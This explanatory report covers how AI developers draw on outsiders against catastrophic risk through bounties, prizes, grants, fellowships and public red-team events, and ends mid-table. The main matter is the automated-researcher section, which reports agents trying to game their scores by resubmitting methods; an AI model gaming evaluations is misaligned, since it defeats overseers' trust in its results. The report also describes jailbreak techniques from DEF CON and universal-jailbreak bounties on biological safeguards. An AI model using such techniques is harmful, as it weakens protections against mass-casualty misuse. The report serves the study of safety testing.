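# How AI developers recruit outside talent and gather outside ideas against catastrophic risk

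## What developers ask outsiders for, and how the practice grew

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They employ people to keep those models from contributing to a disaster, and they also seek help from outsiders, meaning anyone they don't employ. Over the past few years, developers have asked the public how their models could do great harm, paid strangers to get past their safety filters, funded university research, and taken on research fellows for a few months at a time. Charities and volunteers had tried some of these methods first.

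*Catastrophic risk* is the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of vital services. It includes accidents. For example, a fault in an AI system that controls a country's power grid could leave tens of millions of people without electricity for weeks. *Catastrophic misuse* is the part of that risk in which people deliberately use a model to cause the harm, for example by getting a chatbot to coach them through growing and releasing a dangerous virus. The distinction affects whom a developer should ask. A virologist or a fraud investigator can know a great deal about misuse without knowing any machine learning, but a system that goes wrong by itself is mostly a problem for people who can train models and examine how they work internally.

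Developers tend to work from lists of dangers. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in late 2023, it named some categories of catastrophic risk without formally defining the term: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model copying itself and keeping itself running without human help.

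### What the in-house team does

Such a team first tests what a new model can do in each dangerous field. It also does red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its flaws before others do, and forecasts what the next models will be able to do. OpenAI also gave its Preparedness team the job of writing and maintaining a policy that sets out how the company evaluates dangerous capabilities, which protective actions it can take, and who is accountable for the decisions.

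Developers then need people to build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some developers have a separate team for this. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model it released in March 2023, describes some of this work. OpenAI removed some unwanted material from the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. It also built classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, to help it spot customers who broke its rules. The company conceded that these protections are "limited and remain brittle in some cases".

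A team like this can only test for dangers it has thought of and attack its own safeguards in ways its members know. Outsiders are supposed to identify dangers the team has missed and try attacks it doesn't know.

### Six ways of going outside

In a call for misuse scenarios, a developer asks people to describe how someone could do great harm with a model. OpenAI ran one, the Preparedness Challenge, when it launched its Preparedness team. In a prize contest, the organizer sets a problem and pays only for the entries that the judges rate best. An early example was the ELK prize of 2022, on how to get a model to report what it knows. The figures for that prize are on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

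A bounty is an offer to pay for each demonstrated flaw that meets stated conditions. In biology, developers most want to hear about universal jailbreaks, single methods that each get a model past its safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered money for one, and OpenAI (2026) has since made the offer a standing programme.

In the remaining approaches, the developer pays for people's time. A grant supports research that someone does at their own institution, as with OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research post with a mentor, usually without employment at the developer. Anthropic runs a fellowship with several rounds each year. The developer can also hire the person.

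| Way | What the developer asks for | Who may answer | What it pays | Who owns or controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for misuse scenarios | A plausible account of how someone could do great harm with a model | Anyone | At OpenAI, $25,000 in API credits (prepaid use of its models) for each of up to ten entries | OpenAI promised to publish novel entries and announced no ownership terms |
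| Prize contest | A solution to a stated problem | Usually anyone | Cash for winners only; the ELK prize paid $274,000 to 32 winners | Each contest's rules decide |
| Bounty | A working demonstration of a flaw | In biology at OpenAI, applicants whom the company has approved | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | The developer controls publication through a confidentiality agreement |
| Grant | Research in a named area | At OpenAI, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals | $100,000 to $2 million | Researchers normally keep and publish their work |
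| Fellowship | A few months of research with a mentor | Anyone may apply; the developer selects | At Anthropic, $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Fellows aim for a public output, such as a paper |
| Direct hire | Full-time work inside the company | Anyone may apply; the developer selects | A salary | Normally the employer |

In most of these arrangements, the right to publish matters more than legal ownership. A researcher on a grant can publish what went wrong, but someone who broke the safeguards in OpenAI's 2025 bounty could not, because the confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

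The six ways also overlap. The Preparedness Challenge called for scenarios and paid its entrants as a prize contest would, and OpenAI said from the start that it would look for new staff among the top contenders.

### 2015 to 2022: charities, volunteers and the first invited testers

A charity, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), issued the field's first formal call for research proposals, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. Musk pledged $10 million after FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and FLI asked for proposals on short notice. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 applications had arrived by the end of March, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, and FLI announced awards to 37 teams on July 1.

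FLI's figures for the round differ slightly. FLI's press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gave "nearly 300" applicants and planned awards of about $7 million. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives "over 300" applicants and the same $7 million, while a later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million awarded. On any of these figures, about one applicant in eight received money, and the awards covered 6 or 7 percent of the total requested.

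The money funded several teams studying how a system could learn what people want by watching them. Others worked on AI systems that explain their decisions, on human control of weapons, or on the economic effects of automation, and $1.5 million went towards a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Only some of this work was about catastrophe in the sense used here. One grantee, Paul Christiano, later founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran the ELK prize and tested GPT-4.

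There is an unusually frank account of how the process went, because a second funder joined in and wrote about it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable grantmaker, added $1,186,000 after deciding that the good proposals exceeded the $6 million available. It was pleased with the proposals and with the panel's choices, but it recorded a number of problems:

- Some applicants couldn't tell which research was eligible.
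- FLI capped overheads (the share of a grant that a university keeps for its running costs) at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their university.
- FLI told finalists that bids under $100,000 had a better chance, which made a long application less worth writing.

Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets drove away some strong proposals from leading institutions between the two rounds. It also thought this might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, which matters because every model in the rest of this history is a deep learning system. Open Philanthropy concluded that people from the field should read the application materials before they go out.

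Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports FLI's count that the grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy also tried to identify work that would not have happened without the money. Its staff picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more that looked promising and seemed unlikely to have gone ahead otherwise. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement who would quite possibly have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy also said it had become more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue the researchers' existing work.

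A co-funder made these judgements with low confidence and without studying the projects in depth, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication. Even so, nine clear cases out of 37 is a useful base rate for anyone planning an open research call.

Efforts to gather outside talent and ideas were smaller and more informal between 2017 and 2022. Volunteers ran the AI Alignment Prize, where entries per round fell from 40 to 10. The later ELK prize received 197 entries.

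The developers' own practice of outside testing took shape with GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50 from fields such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. It gave them early versions of the model, including one with few protections. In each round, OpenAI guessed where the worst risks lay, tested those areas, added protections and tested again. In one test directly relevant to catastrophic risk, the Alignment Research Center checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

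OpenAI chose these testers for their prior research or experience. It acknowledged that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thought its way of finding them favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already worried about. That is a serious limitation if the purpose is to hear about risks nobody at the firm has considered. The pool appeared broader a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for a model released in 2024, reports more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. But a wider range of languages doesn't guarantee a wider range of professions, which the earlier bias also affected.

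### 2023: promises, a crowd in Las Vegas, and OpenAI's calls

In July 2023 seven companies publicly promised outside testing as part of voluntary commitments to the US government. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern outsiders.

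The companies first promised internal and external red teaming, with independent experts, for every major public release within scope. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. The other promise, fourth on the list, was to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

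According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all these companies had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. Most already did red teaming with their own staff.

But the promises were loose. They covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 fell outside them. A company could satisfy the fourth promise by adding a line to an existing bug bounty. The Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that nobody had settled who would check compliance. Still, OpenAI cited the commitments when it announced its Preparedness team, and Anthropic cited them a year later in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It's hard to know how far the promises led to such programmes and how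 far they gave companies a respectable label for things they already meant to do.

A month after the commitments, the public got its turn. At DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, three organisations (SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence) let anyone who queued up attack eight companies' language models. There were 21 challenges. A participant picked one, talked to a model, and submitted the conversation for grading once they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give these totals for two and a half days:

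| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 |
| Conversations | 17,469 |
| Messages | 164,208 |
| Submissions | 6,384 |
| Accepted submissions | 2,702 |

The organisers' counts imply that graders accepted about 42% of submissions, not the 45.39% given in the slides. The top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings, which were released that year. The methods that worked best were hard to tell apart from ordinary use: asking the model to play a role or write a story, or speaking with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. Users could therefore cause errors without meaning to. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules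 but very easy to lead into inaccuracy. The data can't be used to rank the companies, because the conversations weren't labeled by vendor and some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete systems with extra safety layers.

The event yielded much less on catastrophic risk. None of the 21 challenges dealt with biological or chemical weapons. The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number, and the second most popular was to make the model get arithmetic wrong. The organisers wrote that data on this scale is good for finding systemic harms rather than low-likelihood ones, and catastrophic misuse is among the least likely harms.

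DEF CON did show that the logistics work. The White House drew the same conclusion in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), calling the event a prototype for later ones. The 2024 event was more modest. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants worked on a single model and the organisers concentrated on how people report flaws.

OpenAI then used four of the six ways of seeking outside help within a few months in late 2023. It asked the public for catastrophic misuse scenarios through the Preparedness Challenge, advertised jobs on the Preparedness team, and offered $10 million in research grants with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The grant scheme included a one-year fellowship for graduate students.

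### 2024 to 2026: vetted programmes and standing ones

From 2024, new programmes for testing safeguards typically admitted only applicants whom the developer had vetted and approved. In August 2024, Anthropic invited experienced security researchers and jailbreakers to apply for access to an unreleased safeguard system and offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI opened its first biology bounty in July 2025 to applicants and a list of testers it already trusted. It repeated the arrangement with its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* that August and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* in April 2026. In July 2026 it replaced these separate rounds with what it calls an "ongoing private program".

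Research support grew over the same years. Developers began paying into pooled funds, in which a single body administers money from several contributors. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, is the main example. Anthropic says more than 200 people have gone through its fellows programme since early 2025.

### Did dangerous questions move behind closed doors?

It appears that calls for dangerous knowledge moved from open to vetted, while calls for research ideas stayed open. This pattern is worth checking against the cases because, if it holds, someone designing a programme today could take it as the field's settled practice.

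Research programs have been open to a wide range of applicants. In 2015 anyone with a proposal could apply to FLI. In 2023 OpenAI said that its grants required no prior experience of alignment work and that it especially wanted people new to the field. USC Viterbi's September 2026 notice, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), tells students that they need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, only strong Python programming and an interest in the mission. FLI still turned down seven in eight applicants, but it judged them on the merits of their proposals, whereas the organizers of a vetted bounty must also decide whether they can trust the applicant.

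In 2023 OpenAI let anyone submit a catastrophic misuse scenario, favoured entries with proofs of concept, and published the titles of most of the winners. Two years later it was admitting testers individually and requiring them to keep everything they typed confidential.

Outside testing of dangerous capabilities was selective from the beginning, since OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers in 2022 based on their records. Anthropic's bounty was already invite-only before August 2024. The DEF CON event was open to anyone but avoided weapons. The Preparedness Challenge is therefore the only clear case of an open call for dangerous knowledge. Even so, OpenAI asked entrants for scenarios describing a danger, which is a milder request than the later bounties' call for universal jailbreaks, which are working tools for getting at one. None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI published is about making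 a biological or chemical weapon.

Open contests for breaking models also continued after 2024. In March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held a public contest on AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks across 22 models, and paid out $171,800. The contest is only a partial counterexample, because a government body and a contest company ran it and its 44 target behaviours concerned harmful actions by agents, a broader subject than weapons knowledge.

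Anthropic's challenge of February 2025 fits the claim less well. For a week, Anthropic invited researchers to break a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that each of the eight levels required an answer to a question on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, so this was a call for ways past weapons safeguards. To the extent that people could join without vetting, the challenge went against the supposed trend and matched Anthropic's statement the previous August that its bounty would begin invite-only and widen later.

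OpenAI's 2025 round already required an application or an invitation, as well as a confidentiality agreement, so the switch to a "private" programme in 2026 was also a smaller change than the word suggests. That year OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

Developers began to ask outsiders for something more dangerous, working attacks on biological and chemical safeguards, and mostly vetted the people they asked from the start. There was hardly any earlier open period, so the practice did not generally move from open to vetted. On at least one occasion anyone could submit a description of a danger, but demonstrating one in biology has usually required the developer's approval. The February 2025 challenge is the most likely exception.

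## Deciding what to do in-house and what to put to outsiders

A developer working against catastrophic risk first has to decide whether to give a job to its own staff or to outsiders. Staff are usually the better choice when the job requires access to unreleased models, secrecy or speed. Outsiders are better when it requires specialist knowledge, or when the developer hopes to hear ideas that don't rest on the staff's assumptions. Either option can be cheaper.

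In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied a $7.5 million grant in February 2026, OpenAI describes which alignment research it thinks suits AI companies and which suits outsiders. Alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI sees companies like itself as well placed to do work that depends on the newest models and a great deal of computing power, and safety work closely tied to building and releasing a model. But it writes that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful inquiry, such as conceptual and theoretical work and exploratory projects that may not fit any one company's plans.

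A company can lack what economists call a comparative advantage in a task even when its staff are better at it than outsiders. Suppose OpenAI's researchers would beat a university mathematician at both training experiments and proofs. If they are far better at the experiments but only slightly better at the proofs, they should still leave the proofs to the mathematician, because every week they spend on a proof is a week they can't spend on experiments that nobody else can run.

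OpenAI also gave another reason: today's main methods might stop working as models improve, and the field would then need research that never depended on them, which OpenAI calls "uncorrelated" work. The company was explaining a donation and offered no data, so this is a hypothesis. Research on crowdsourcing in other fields can test parts of it.

### What happened when firms published problems they couldn't solve

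Some of the most detailed data come from InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. Firms post research problems there with a cash prize, and anyone with internet access can register to solve them. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms in 10 countries. In most cases the firm's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes for years. The same laboratories judged the submissions without knowing who had written them.

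| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| People registered on the site | Up to 80,000 |
| People who opened at least one full problem | 14,659 |
| People who submitted at least one solution | 993 |
| People who won a prize | 59 |
| Problems solved | 49 of 166 |

Outsiders solved 29.5% of a set of problems, most of which the firms' own staff had failed to solve. That is a good rate for hard problems, but it doesn't show how outsiders compare with staff in general. The firms chose which problems to post, and Jeppesen and Lakhani say the firms may have picked ones they thought unimportant to their strategy or easy for outsiders to solve. With another year, the staff might also have solved some of the 49 problems that outsiders did, but nobody knows how many.

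For every problem, the firm also drafted a statement of two or three pages, with help from InnoCentive's staff, that included a test of success. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat a clear problem and a clear criterion as preconditions for using this kind of market. Some catastrophic-risk work meets them, such as finding a universal jailbreak, where the test is whether it gets answers to the whole set of forbidden questions. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers does not, because nobody has an agreed way to check the answer.

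### Access to models and equipment

Some work needs things that only the developer has. For example, testing whether a new model can guide someone through making a nerve agent requires access to that model, preferably in a version that hasn't yet been trained to refuse.

Needing equipment also seems to deter outsiders. On InnoCentive, 58% of the problems required a solution that the solver had made work in practice, while the rest required only a written proposal. People who opened a problem of the first kind were significantly less likely to submit anything. Jeppesen and Lakhani note that many people lack the equipment for such problems, but add that these problems may simply be harder.

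A developer can still lend outsiders its resources. OpenAI gave its GPT-4 testers early versions of the model, and it says projects backed by the Alignment Project may receive computing power as well as money. The main burden of lending is staff time, since someone has to check the borrowers and support them. That is manageable for a few specialists but not for an open call with hundreds of entrants, where the need for access becomes a strong reason to keep the work in-house.

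### Secrecy

InnoCentive showed the public only an abstract of each problem. To read the rest, a person had to accept terms on confidentiality and the transfer of intellectual property. On average, 241 people read the full text of a problem and about 10 submitted a solution, so a firm revealed its problem to roughly 24 people for every solution it received. InnoCentive didn't screen these readers, and registration required only a name, an email address and a list of scientific interests.

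A chemicals company can tolerate the risk that someone breaks a confidentiality agreement, because the loss is financial and the company can sue. A developer that circulated a precise account of where its biological safeguards are weakest would be distributing an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads, and a lawsuit could not make people forget it. The InnoCentive record is therefore weak evidence for sending out dangerous questions under a standard confidentiality agreement.

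Usually only part of a problem needs to be kept secret, though. A developer could ask in public for better ways to notice that one person is spreading a project across many accounts, without saying what the project might be. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that when nobody solves a broadcast problem, one possible reason is that the firm divided it badly and the pieces interact in ways it hadn't understood. A developer that removes the dangerous part of a problem before publishing it can make the same mistake, by also removing whatever made the problem hard.

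### Speed and cost

Solvers on InnoCentive had a median of 108 days to answer, and winning solutions arrived on average 84 days after the firm posted the problem, not counting the time spent writing up the problem and judging the entries. A developer with a release date three weeks away can't rely on an open call. But the quickest winning solution took two days, and some of these firms had already spent years on the problems they posted, so an open call may be quick for a question that has had the staff stuck since last year.

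The prizes look cheap. They averaged $29,689, with a median of $25,000, and a firm that saw no acceptable solution could keep its money. Solvers who answered Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey had spent about 43 hours each on their submissions. At ten submissions per problem, that comes to more than 400 hours of work, and 65% of these solvers had doctorates. Winners had put in about 112 hours on average and losers 33. The entrants carried nearly all the risk, since only 6% of the people who submitted anything ever won. (The survey reached 320 of the 993, who had worked on less valuable and more popular problems than the rest, so the hours are approximate.)

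Raising the prize may not improve the ideas. In early results described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, the researcher Bayus found that larger prizes brought more entries but were unrelated to how creative the entries were. On InnoCentive, larger prizes went with fewer submissions, probably because firms offered more for harder problems. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied the prize while holding the problem fixed.

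There is also evidence that contests cost less than other ways of consulting outsiders. *Crowdsourcing* (2012) compared online idea competitions with focus groups as ways to gather ideas about mobile phones for older people. The competitions produced more and better ideas at a lower cost per idea, while the focus groups allowed richer conversation with users. But a developer deciding whether to consult outsiders at all needs a comparison with its own staff, and it has to count the time spent reading entries. *Crowd Evaluation and Idea Selection for Implementation* (2019) describes finding the promising ideas in a large pool as a challenge for organisations. At an AI company, the people able to do that reading are often those with the least time. Bounty submissions are easier to assess, because the developer pays for flaws that it can reproduce.

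### Specialist knowledge

No developer can employ an expert in every field through which a catastrophe might come. Jeppesen and Lakhani mainly asked which outsiders solve problems, and they expected people from other fields to do well because they bring different methods. They had each solver rate the problem from 1 (inside the solver's own field) to 7 (outside it). After correcting for people choosing which problems to attempt, they found that each step away from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, or about a fifth across the whole scale.

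In one case, a laboratory couldn't explain an abnormality in a research programme, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the firm. A protein crystallographer, who wouldn't normally have come across a toxicology problem, explained it with methods routine in her field. In another case, four people won prizes for four different solutions to the same food-technology problem. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small farming business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist.

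These stories are more impressive than the statistics. The analysis included only 39 winners, and when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out team entries, the effect of distance was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the smaller sample. The average solver gave a score of 2.9, below the 4 that marks the boundary of the field. People who knew they had nothing to offer presumably never entered, and the researchers suspect that success would fall at greater distances. They warn against concluding that a firm should simply hand its problems to experts from remote fields.

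Women in the survey sample were about twice as likely as men to have won (7 of 32 women, against 32 of 288 men). Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that scientific institutions have kept talented women at the margins, where they develop different approaches, but also acknowledge that women may enter only when very confident. Either explanation is a reason not to recruit solely through prestigious laboratories.

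Nearly three-quarters of the winners had reused, in whole or in part, a solution that they or somebody else had already worked out. This may matter more to a developer than the finding about distance. If banks already know how to link many accounts to one fraudster, a developer should find the bank investigators before it asks its own engineers to start from nothing. Brabham (2012), in *The myth of amateur crowds*, draws a compatible conclusion from the wider research. He finds that crowds consist largely of self-selected professionals and experts, although newspapers describe them as amateurs.

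An open call is most useful when the developer doesn't know which field has the answer. A developer that knows it needs virologists can approach some directly instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### Ideas that don't share the staff's assumptions

InnoCentive's data can't show how outside ideas compare with in-house ones, because companies' own staff had usually given up on a problem before it reached the site. *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (Poetz and Schreier, 2012) made that comparison at a company that sells baby products. The company's professionals and ordinary users proposed ideas for the same real problem, the users through a contest. Executives then scored every idea for novelty, benefit to customers and feasibility without knowing which group it came from.

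The users' ideas scored significantly higher on novelty and customer benefit and somewhat lower on feasibility. Their ideas were also among the very best for novelty and benefit more often than chance would predict. *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (Moulvi, 2013), a summary of the study on a commercial blog, reports that only six of the 22 ideas the executives considered highly novel came from professionals. The study covered one company and one problem, and it measured executives' opinions rather than sales.

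Rotterdam School of Management describes a study at the Japanese retailer Muji that did compare sales. After three years, the average product that began as a user's idea had earned five times the revenue of one from a designer. The user products were also much more likely to survive Muji's three-year trial period. This supports Poetz and Schreier's result, but if Muji manufactured only the most promising user ideas, the comparison makes users' ideas look better than they typically are.

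Parents know things about feeding a baby that a product designer may not. For catastrophic risk, their nearest equivalents are people who work with the systems an attacker would use or damage, such as grid operators or DNA-synthesis clerks. These people could plausibly add dangers to a developer's list. The case for asking outsiders is weaker for technical solutions. In the baby-products study, all the ideas scored high on feasibility, so the users' lower scores did little harm. In alignment, feasibility is usually the obstacle, and a novel plan for controlling a very capable system is worth little until somebody shows that it works. Muji could also learn from sales which ideas had been good, whereas the corresponding evidence for a developer would come from a catastrophe it is trying to prevent.

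Some AI researchers would say the field isn't short of ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. If so, a public call for ideas adds to a pile that nobody has time to read. This is a serious objection to calls for general suggestions. It has less force against OpenAI's argument, because a company's staff already know about the directions they find exciting, and the company may still lack an idea it needs.

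### When 200 outside ideas beat ten good ones

Outside ideas can be worth collecting even though most will be worse than the staff's, because a developer that wants a solution needs only the best one.

Suppose the staff produce ten ideas with an average quality of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and outsiders send in 200 ideas with an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.74. The staff's best idea therefore has an expected quality of 1 + 0.5 × 1.54, or about 1.77. The outsiders' best has an expected quality of about 2.74, even though their average idea is far worse.

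That assumes the outsiders think independently. If they have all read the same papers, their ideas share strengths and weaknesses. Let $r$ be the correlation between the quality of any two outside ideas. Each idea's quality is then

$$q_i = \sqrt{r}\,c + \sqrt{1-r}\,e_i$$

where $c$ is the part that all the ideas share and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to one of them, each with mean 0 and spread 1. The shared part lifts or sinks every entry together, so picking the best entry gains nothing from it. Only the individual part helps, and its spread has shrunk to $\sqrt{1-r}$. The expected best is therefore $2.74\sqrt{1-r}$.

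| Correlation between outside ideas | Expected best outside idea | Better source (staff's best: 1.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | Outsiders |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | Outsiders |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | Outsiders |
| 0.58 | 1.78 | About equal |
| 0.75 | 1.37 | Staff |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | Staff |

At a correlation of 0.75, the 200 entries are worth about as much as seven independent ones. Doubling the entries to 400 would raise the expected best only from 1.37 to about 1.48, while lowering the correlation to 0.5 would raise it to 1.94. An organiser in this position should spend the next dollar on reaching a different profession rather than on more publicity in the same forum. High correlation is a realistic worry, since the Alignment Research Center found that most of its 197 ELK entries explored approaches its staff had also considered.

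The calculation leans on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- It treats the staff's ideas as independent of one another. If they too have a correlation of 0.75, their expected best falls to 1.38, and the two groups tie at that level.
- It assumes that judges can recognise the best idea. If the judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, independent outsiders lose their whole advantage: the idea the judges pick has an expected quality of about 1.37 from outside and 1.38 from the staff.
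- It ignores the cost of reading 200 entries.
- It counts only the best idea. That suits a search for a solution, or for one method that breaks a safeguard. A developer compiling a list of dangers wants every serious entry that isn't already on the list, so overlap with the staff's list matters more than the quality of the top entry.

### What automated researchers change

Developers can now use AI models instead of staff or outsiders for some of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic released a study in which its Claude models worked as alignment researchers and competed, in a loose sense, with 28 people. The study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its other title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes it better. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship,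 so it is partly the product of an outside programme.

Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks (standard tests) can measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means dropping a correct answer because the user believes something else. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the problem out of a small public model, trained that model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

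The company Surge AI supplied the 28 people, all vetted experts. Each had at least a year of technical AI safety experience (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team then implemented each idea and scored it in the same way.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Their methods also held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's most striking comparison, for deception, is between the agents' winning methods, which closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, and all the human ideas, which averaged 20%. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, it puts Claude's 20% ahead.

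Anthropic declines to call this a direct comparison, mainly because the humans submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents could look at their scores and revise. Revising mattered more because a method that failed to improve even one of the three to five benchmarks scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that their 28 recruits may not represent the strongest researchers.

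The agents could have won comfortably by making more attempts, without having better ideas than people. The humans supplied about four ideas per failure, while the agents could make 150 attempts. If both drew ideas from the same bell curve, the best of four independent ideas would on average lie about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 150 about 2.65. This is only a rough guide, because the agents' attempts built on one another, but it hardly matters to a developer whether the agents won through better ideas or more of them. The attempts were cheap at the study's rates of about $4 an hour in model use for an agent, against $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, before the cost of the processors, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

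Another part of the study is more discouraging for anyone who collects outside ideas. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. They also gave five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks. The search was more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the teams with no human ideas finished highest.

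That doesn't mean outside ideas are useless. The human ideas came from people who had published on these problems, and the agents had read the same literature, so the ideas probably had a lot in common with what the agents already knew. The test included no ideas from distant fields such as crystallography. The agents also relied on other people's published work. In one test on sycophancy, the score dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review, although Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

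Perhaps agents can supply unusual ideas too. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another AI model judged surprising, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas did. The novel method for power seeking made the model much safer in simulated conversations than the ordinary method had, but the one for sycophancy did worse than its ordinary counterpart. The trial covered only two problems and an AI model judged novelty, so it's too early to leave the search for uncorrelated ideas to agents.

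For now, the study gives developers a good reason to stop asking outsiders for untested, one-off ways to raise scores on established benchmarks. Human outsiders have more to offer where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have measured, and catastrophic failures are likely to be both. An outsider who notices such a failure and builds a good test for it gives the agents a way to measure progress.

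Outsiders could also check the agents' work. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even honest agents could give the developer false confidence by producing research that looks convincing but contains critical errors, because much of alignment consists of vague tasks on which neither people nor agents can reliably spot a mistake. An outside reviewer would help catch these errors only if they make different mistakes from the staff and the agents, so choosing reviewers raises the same correlation problem as choosing contestants.

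Insiders still have access to models that outsiders don't. In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The winning recipe used only about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets. Many outsiders could have put it together, but they would have needed Anthropic's permission to try it on that model.

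### Which jobs to send out

The recommendations below are judgements. The evidence behind them is strongest for narrow technical problems with a clear test and weakest for discovering unknown dangers. The last column gives the circumstance most likely to reverse each choice.

| Job | Who should do it | Main reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities | Staff, with a few invited specialists | The work needs the model itself and has a deadline | The developer can lend early access for long enough |
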